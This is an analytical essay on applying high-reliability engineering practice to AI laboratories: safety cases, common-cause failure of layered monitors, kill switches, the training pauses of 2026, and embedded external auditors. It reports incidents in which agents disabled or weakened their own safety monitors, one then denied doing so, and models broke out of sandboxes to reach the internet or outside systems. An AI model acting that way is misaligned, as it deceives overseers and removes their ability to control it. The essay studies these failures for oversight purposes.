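The measure has serious drawbacks for this purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity also does not directly measure what a model is inclined to do. OpenAI suggests that the requirements for passing the first level should focus on how well people can monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

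### Safety cases for training runs

A company can use thresholds to decide when it needs more evidence, and a safety case to organise that evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. An operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, which is more demanding than showing that it has followed a list of rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies use safety cases when deciding whether to develop a model, as well as whether to deploy it.

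For the closed network of practice machines, the main claim might be that the next training run will not harm any outside organisation. The team could support it with three smaller claims: agents cannot reach the internet, a monitor will detect it if they do, and staff can then stop them in time. The team lists its evidence under each claim, such as the results of attacks on the network. A reviewer can then look for weaknesses. For example, the attackers may have used last month's model, or the monitor and the stop button may depend on the same server.

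Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They relied on that record and did not look hard enough for the hazard.

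On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

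The documents would cover the model's training, the isolation of its environment and the monitoring of its actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that staff would also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and the run could not proceed if this exceeded set limits. They would use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the isolated environment, which avoids testing the barriers against an outdated model.

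OpenAI also wants people to argue against each case. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague outside the team that wrote the case would prepare a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom could veto the run. OpenAI would also prepare a plan to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermined the case. This part of the proposal most resembles nuclear change control.

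OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These reviews fill an important gap, because the September guidelines had covered only training. This is OpenAI's own account, and a company can hold reviews without being willing to fail a model, though the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI is sometimes willing to do so.

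thezvi thinks the September guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts that they would add up to an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of risks, since the list may be incomplete. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, as the definition of a near miss in aviation would suggest.

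An oil platform is much the same the day after its safety case is approved, whereas training changes the model. A safety case that leaders approve on Monday therefore has to cover a model that will not exist until Friday. The team can handle this by stating the conditions its argument depends on and testing them at each checkpoint. If the argument depends on the monitor catching 95% of staged incidents, and it catches only 80% in a test halfway through the run, the approval should lapse and the run should stop until the team has repaired the monitor or made a new case that does not rely on it.

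## Containing failures and stopping the work in time

When a safety case lapses, a person or a machine has to stop the run. High reliability organisations prepare for this by putting several independent layers of protection between a fault and a disaster, giving every member the right to halt operations, and having members practise improvising for when the layers fail.

The crew of United Airlines Flight 232 had to improvise on 19 July 1989. Their DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems so that the pilots could still steer if one or two failed, but a fan disc in the tail engine broke apart and the debris cut the lines of all three. No procedure covered this because the designers had thought it practically impossible. With help from a DC-10 instructor who was a passenger, the crew worked out how to steer by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They crash-landed at Sioux City,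 Iowa, about 44 minutes after the failure, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Suppose an AI laboratory has three safeguards against an agent that attacks outside companies: a network block, an automatic monitor and a human reviewer. Each misses 1 case in 10. If they fail independently, all three will miss 1 case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three at once. This cause operates in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 case in 100. The rest of each safeguard's failures, 0.09 per case, are still independent. The chance that all three miss is therefore about

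0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107,

or 1 in 93. The laboratory is nearly 11 times less safe than it thought. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the table shows how little extra safeguards help against it.

| Number of safeguards | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
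| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

If a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, no number of safeguards can bring the chance of them all failing together below 1 in 100. If the laboratory keeps three safeguards and halves the shared fraction, that chance falls to about 1 in 171. Working to find the shared cause therefore reduces the risk more than adding a fourth safeguard.

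The figure of a tenth is invented, but a laboratory can estimate its own by running the same 1,000 staged incidents through all three safeguards and counting those that all three miss. It should find about 1 if the failures are independent and about 11 if a tenth are shared. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference, because each would miss about 100 incidents either way. The joint test can only expose shared weaknesses that the staged incidents trigger.

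People may also take more risks because they trust a backup. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that *Challenger*'s managers relied partly on backup O-rings, although the failure of a main ring could make its backup fail too. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake by giving an agent wider access because three monitors are watching it.

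### Why AI safeguards fail together

The cheapest way to monitor an AI agent is often to use another copy of the same model, or a close relative. The monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent, because it learnt from the same data. Three copies of a model that vote on whether an action looks safe are therefore closer to one safeguard than to three. Models from different companies should share fewer weaknesses, but they may still make some of the same mistakes because they have learnt from much of the same text.

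OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three safeguards meant to reinforce one another. Monitoring detects worrying behaviour, alignment makes it less likely, and security measures limit what a model can reach. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models", so that all three safeguards improve as models become more capable. People cannot review everything thousands of agents do, so some reliance on models is unavoidable. But if related models run the monitors, grade behaviour in training and look for security vulnerabilities, a flaw they share could weaken all three.

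A single human mistake can also cause several failures at once. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions that lasted from 10 to 34 hours. The instructions said that web access should be off, but one wrong setting had left the test environment connected to the internet. This removed the main barrier for all four models. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight or coordinate with each other.

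Calculations of how much protection layered safeguards provide usually also assume that the hazard does not interfere with the safeguards. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened their monitoring during routine coding jobs, and that one of them then denied it. OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or have a tendency to evade monitoring. The answer matters for how the company trains its next model, but under either explanation it lost a safeguard it was relying on.

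A laboratory can reduce these dependencies by using layers that work in different ways. For example, a network with no outside connection fails for different reasons than a language model that reads transcripts. OpenAI now designs its networks so that an agent cannot reach the internet by taking over a single task or supporting service.

### The right to stop

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld retell the story of a seaman on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so commanders sent the planes already in the air to bases on land until the crew found it. They praised the seaman at a ceremony the next day.

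The seaman knew why a lost tool was dangerous, and his commanders thought the expensive interruption caused by his report was worthwhile. An employee at an AI laboratory may be less sure that an odd message in a log is dangerous. However, an AI laboratory can usually stop work more safely than a carrier can. Pausing a training run wastes money, whereas halting landings on a carrier can leave aircraft running out of fuel over the sea. The main exceptions are AI agents that operate live services or have stopped halfway through a change to one.

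In August, OpenAI announced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. On 20 September, a model in training bypassed the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

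NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have assumed that nothing serious was wrong because the automatic stop had not triggered. If so, the automatic stop and the staff were not independent layers of protection, because the failure of the first slowed the second. If the alert was serious enough for the August rule to apply, the rule did not get the work stopped on time, about a month after OpenAI had announced it.

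The incident also drew political attention. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that US lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches at the time. A law requiring one would not have helped much here, because OpenAI already had an automatic stop and it did not work.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

After the September incident, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room. Every research job must register with it and get an identification number. Whenever a job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. Once somebody withdraws permission, the model produces nothing more for that job, whether or not the job cooperates.

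OpenAI's *Control Room* says that model output stops within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. Railway air brakes work on the same principle, coming on when a hose breaks and the pressure drops.

The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to stop the job. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors first detecting a problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to investigate. A response that meets both deadlines can therefore take an hour, and Control Room accounts for about 1% of it. The next table assumes that an agent runs one command every ten seconds, a made-up but not extreme rate.

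| Delay before the agent stops | Commands by one agent | Commands by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (Control Room's maximum) | 3 or 4 | 3,500 |
| 18 minutes (from the start of the September incident to a person's acknowledgement) | about 110 | about 110,000 |
| 1 hour (OpenAI's two 30-minute limits) | 360 | 360,000 |
| 2¾ hours (the whole September incident) | about 1,000 | about 1 million |

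Most of these commands would be harmless, and many agents work more slowly than this. But a laboratory cannot rely on people to intervene between an agent's first bad action and its second. If the second action could do serious harm, an automatic control has to block it, or the agent must lack the permission to take it.

A laboratory could let its monitors stop jobs without waiting for a person, but the cost of false alarms limits how often this makes sense. Suppose that each half-hour pause wastes $20,000 of computing time and that 1 alert in 100 is real. Pausing at every alert then costs $2 million for each real incident. That is worth paying if a typical incident would cost another company $10 million, but not if it would delete a few temporary files. The laboratory should therefore match the automatic response to the harm that an agent could do with its permissions.

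CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. The system only cuts off further output from the model, so an ordinary program that the agent has already started can continue to run.

### What the laboratory can still undo

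Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. Inside the laboratory, staff can often do both by restoring files from backups, cancelling passwords and returning to a copy of the model saved before a bad stretch of training. This works well only if they made the backups beforehand and stored them where the agent could not alter them.

Once a failure affects people outside the laboratory, the laboratory depends on others to contain it. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI found 53 cases in which images users had provided to ChatGPT ended up on public image-hosting sites. The company can ask the sites to delete the images, but it cannot know who has already copied them.

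The people affected may also be able to limit the damage if they hear about it soon enough. After OpenAI's agents got into a government statistics portal in Australia, the company took 84 days to notify the agency that runs it. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A laboratory that cannot reverse an action should at least be able to identify and notify those affected quickly, which requires complete logs and someone whose job is to contact them.

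Models can also leave the laboratory. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model from every customer, much as aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. If it publishes the model's weights or a thief copies them, it permanently loses this ability, because other people can run the copies on their own machines, where Control Room has no power over them.

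### Training for surprise

The best argument for high reliability organisations, despite these problems, is that they do not need to foresee every failure. Nobody had trained the crew of Flight 232 to fly without hydraulics. The captain, Al Haynes, later credited training that taught crews to pool their knowledge instead of leaving every decision to the captain. A laboratory whose staff practise working together on unfamiliar problems could also handle failures that its hazard analyses missed.

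This defence is strong at the level of the whole company. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then provided a more limited and secure way to run code, and reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI has not published a plan that described this response in advance. Staff seem to have assembled much of it from existing procedures, as high reliability organisations practise doing.

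Stopping the work gives staff time to respond to a failure. Flight 232's crew had 44 minutes, which they used to make small changes in thrust and see how the aircraft responded. Although the aircraft was badly damaged, it responded consistently enough for them to learn from these attempts. An agent that is still running may change its approach when someone blocks it, so staff may learn less from each attempt. Thousands of agents may also be doing this at once, while a flight crew has one aircraft to save.

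People can improvise only with controls that still work. The pilots had lost their hydraulics but still had two engines. A laboratory likewise needs a control, such as the ability to cut power to a group of machines, that doesn't depend on systems an agent might compromise. Automatic stops and tight permissions don't replace resilience, but they give people the time it requires.

The older practice also causes difficulty when agents do some of the work. Leveson and colleagues describe the HRO view that front-line workers may have to invent new actions, or get round "foolish" rules, to keep a system safe. Sailors and controllers have earned this freedom through years of training. One of the OpenAI agents in October was also improvising when it treated an instruction not to send chat messages as permission to switch off safety alerts. Until a laboratory has good evidence about an agent's judgement,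 it should let the agent stop and ask for help but not reinterpret a safety rule.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped work for safety reasons several times in 2026. The table lists the main cases. In pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
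| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face | Some resumed fairly quickly; others were still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To strengthen and test its research systems and extend monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather more evidence of alignment first | Until 28 August |
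| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some security evaluations | Agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | The incident of 20 September | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Shelved |
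| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | To improve security and alignment | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date of 28 August, and Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the length of the company's first pause. Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) links that pause to agents in test environments that had acted on the internet without authority.

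These pauses cost the companies time and money. OpenAI says its new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The companies could have appeared careful at less expense, which suggests that appearance was not their only motive.

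But most of the pauses followed an incident, so they are better evidence that companies react to incidents than that they stop work in time. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The clearest exception to pausing after an incident is OpenAI's decision in August to hold back much of its work on Astra, which followed from a capability threshold it had set in advance.

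OpenAI's September pause also shows what a restart should involve. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of agents tried to break out of the company's research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and incorrect settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

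Two agents disabled monitoring, one on 3 October and the other on 6 October. OpenAI's tests had concentrated on whether agents could break out, but these two were doing permitted work inside the company. The tests were still worthwhile, but they could support a restart only to the extent that they covered the ways things might go wrong.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had restarted frontier AI training more than three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had just reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

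### Anthropic's delay and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic's latest pause is unusual because the company says no incident caused it. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay, which moved pretraining from November to January. He says Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

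The delay fits poorly with a change Anthropic made earlier in the year. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that a new version had dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By September, Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had reported a pause, although the company had earlier said it would not need one if its safety guardrails were followed.

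Anthropic has therefore paused at least twice since it dropped its promise to do so. Its defenders can reasonably argue that these pauses matter more than a policy's wording, especially as Amodei describes a race in which leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

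Managers can pause voluntarily when they already think it is wise, so a promise to pause matters when they would prefer to continue, perhaps because a rival is about to release a better model. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents Anthropic's new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company remains free to drop them in that situation.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. It also argues that the delay was not new, because the company had told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The two descriptions probably refer to the same delay, so the table above counts it once. The post accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

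Amodei does not go further because he considers a general halt to AI development both impossible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants a law barring companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. The law would closely resemble the pledge that Anthropic dropped, but would also bind Anthropic's competitors. The proposal does not yet include specific levels.

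He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait that does not apply to safety work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model to estimate how long such waits would delay AI that far exceeds human ability. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In the model, the effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The exact numbers depend on a speculative forecast, but this explanation is plausible.

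In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's proposals but thinks they fall far short. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development and an international agreement, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to pursue that agreement. He and Amodei disagree about how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. A few well-used months could make a large difference if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, the pauses of 2026 were far too short, however well the companies used them.

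### Deciding in advance when to stop

A laboratory can improve its own procedures without settling that disagreement, starting by writing down, before each run, the events that will stop it. For example, the run could stop if an agent contacts an outside system, if a monitor goes offline for more than a minute, or if the monitor's score on staged incidents falls below an agreed level. A vague condition such as "We will pause if we become concerned" leaves the decision to tired people under pressure. The document should also name the person who can approve a restart and the evidence that person must see. OpenAI said in September that it would resume when it was "confident" of its additional safeguards, which is hard for anyone else to check.

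The people who carry out the stop need practice. Staff can start a harmless test job, raise a realistic alert without warning and measure how long the job takes to stop. In some drills they should secretly disable the automatic stop, because the September incident showed that people may hesitate when it fails. They should hold other drills at night and when the usual manager is away.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop will work. By the 3/n rule for clean records, 30 successes in a row show only that the stop fails less than about 1 time in 10. A laboratory can test the software hundreds of times a day, but people will not tolerate being woken that often. At one drill a month, 30 drills would take two and a half years, and the staff and systems would change in that time. The laboratory should therefore treat human intervention as a fairly unreliable safeguard, even after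 good results, and set agents' permissions accordingly.

An organisation can set limits on an agent by starting from the time people need to stop it. For example, staff may take an hour to stop an agent that emails customers. At one email every ten seconds, the agent could send 360 bad messages in that time. If the mail server accepts only five emails an hour from each agent, at most five would go out in that hour, even if every monitor misses the problem. Permissions should also expire when the task ends, so an agent that runs longer than expected gradually loses the ability to do harm.

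A laboratory can widen access in the same way, by granting only access it could take back. Staff might use a new model on copies of real data before it touches the originals, and selected customers might use it on the laboratory's servers before everyone else can. At each stage, before letting more people in, the laboratory should test that it can withdraw the model by actually doing so, including from all the customer tasks that depend on it. Publishing the weights should come last, if at all, because the laboratory cannot recall them.

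## Letting people outside the laboratory check the work

OpenAI decides whether its own safety cases are good enough, and Anthropic will decide when its training pause should end. A nuclear operator or an aircraft maker cannot make such decisions alone, however good its safety culture. US nuclear plants need a federal licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at each one. Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator certifies it. The Straits Times explains that a UN agency maintains common rules for the national regulators.

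Outside checks can fail too. Japan had a nuclear regulator before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that the country's system of governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious problems persisted while everyone followed the formal procedures. The histories of American nuclear power and the Boeing 737 MAX help explain why some outside checks work better than others.

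### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In October 1979 the presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By December the companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

INPO sends a team to each plant for around two weeks, about every two years. The team includes experienced people on loan from other companies. Its members watch operators at work and in the simulator, follow maintenance crews, and compare what they see with INPO's written criteria. They tell the plant's managers where the plant falls short of the industry's best practice, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5. The next team checks whether the managers have fixed the problems.

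INPO cannot close a plant or fine its owner. Its influence comes partly from embarrassment, because chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting. The grades also affect what owners pay for insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer uses them when it sets premiums. INPO keeps its detailed reports confidential, which makes plant staff more willing to speak openly but prevents the public from checking its work.

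These pressures were not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Early the next year INPO's president took his criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO had understood the problem well before the NRC acted, but it needed the shutdown to get the owner to respond.

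American nuclear plants improved after 1979. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. Plants ran at less than 60% of their capacity in 1980 and at about 90% two decades later. No American power reactor has melted down in the more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation since Three Mile Island.

That record is good but limited evidence about INPO. By the 3/n rule, 4,000 reactor-years without a meltdown put the rate below about 1 in 1,300 per reactor per year, so a country with 94 reactors could still have one every 14 years. In the same period, the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and some weak plants closed. Nobody can separate INPO's contribution from these changes. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the lid of the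 reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's reviewers nor federal inspectors had caught it.

### How Boeing certified the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX also had a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on the agency's behalf. Regulators had delegated work this way for decades, for the sensible reason that Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than the FAA's staff did.

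The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. As Barkett and colleagues describe, MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. The company also wanted regulators to treat the MAX as a variant of the existing 737, so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

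A congressional investigation found that the FAA had lacked important information. For example, Boeing did not tell the FAA that in 2012 one of its test pilots, in a simulator, took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The FAA's own engineers raised concerns about the certification, but their managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues conclude that trust built over decades of successful collaboration had replaced independent verification.

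INPO and the FAA both relied on industry experts. But INPO's visiting experts work for other companies and gain nothing if the plant gets a good grade, whereas the Boeing employees were judging a product their employer urgently wanted to sell. A laboratory's internal safety team is in much the same position as those Boeing employees, even if every member is honest.

### Why an AI laboratory is harder to inspect

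People learn to assess frontier models largely by building them. Barkett and colleagues argue that expertise therefore concentrates inside the companies, and that outsiders fall further behind each year. David Victor, who wrote the Los Angeles Times article on nuclear regulation and sits on an INPO advisory board, is more hopeful. He thinks enough top engineers worry about AI to staff a peer review system if it pays them well.

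Inspectors also need access to things that companies have good reason to keep secret, such as a model's weights and training methods. These are valuable to competitors and thieves, and each additional person or computer with access makes a leak more likely. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix showing the risks of each type of access. A laboratory can use this kind of analysis to match security measures to each request, which is more constructive than refusing all requests on security grounds.

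Outside testers can also cause accidents. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during other organisations' cyber evaluations, with some safeguards reduced. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in one of these evaluations, while the security firm Irregular had intended its tests to be isolated. Testers therefore need the same precautions as the laboratory.

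A nuclear inspector who returns after two years finds mostly the same reactor, but at the pace Anthropic estimates, the length of the tasks AI models can complete grows about 64-fold in that time.

The hardest problem is the lack of a mature standard to inspect against. INPO had to write its own criteria too, but it could learn from a navy that had run reactors for 25 years, and its first president had commanded the first nuclear submarine. AI inspectors have no comparable experience to draw on. Barkett and colleagues warn that without a mature standard, whatever the companies already do becomes the standard.

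### What a rigorous audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes starting with audits, which it defines as rigorous checking by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with applicable standards. They examine its released products, the models it uses internally, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety.

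The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how confident the auditors can be:

- At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system. They can query several versions of the model and see a limited amount of internal information.
- A more extensive audit takes months and covers the company's practices as well. Auditors see partly inside the model, read unredacted safety cases, interview staff in several departments and monitor some activity continuously.
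- At the highest level, auditors look for active deception by the company. They need a full understanding of its systems, computing hardware and governance, and could give assurance strong enough for an international treaty.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the lowest level of audit as a baseline for frontier AI. Fortune (2026) notes that this level resembles laboratories' existing outside evaluations. Evidence about HRO practices comes mostly from more extensive audits, because auditors who only query a model cannot find out whether staff ignored an alert. The evidence listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews with safety, security, policy and product teams.

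Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining a finished model would not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. This is the main argument for putting evaluators inside the company. Apollo sells evaluations, however, so it has a financial interest in the conclusion.

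### METR inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun letting people outside the laboratory check its work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions publicly but may not reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators are starting with less access. SecureBio,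 a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

METR's work has already produced a useful disagreement. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached the early warning threshold, at which AI would speed up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement matters because reaching the threshold is supposed to trigger stronger security and monitoring.

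Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR also estimated the acceleration itself. METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On simple arithmetic, AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to 1.8 years of progress per year. That is just below the threshold, but the uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than the gap.

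Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Such redactions are hard to avoid when the subject is how to make better models quickly. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but they at least know it. METR also had 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic.

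Earlier reviews gave outsiders less information. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from an earlier model automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to show this. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, the reviewers admit that they sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. They also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR may have had to make these compromises to get access at all, but an INPO team would find them strange, since INPO grades plants so that chief executives can compare them.

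Six people may also be too few. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and procedures established over decades. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Suzu Labs sells AI security services, but his objection is reasonable. A small team can investigate a few questions well and should say which ones it did not investigate.

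Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator raises a different problem, a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need independence and should not hold equity in the company they assess. But Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture's specialists may do excellent work, but a firm that hopes to keep a large commercial partner has a reason to soften bad news.

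### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research plans for six people to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

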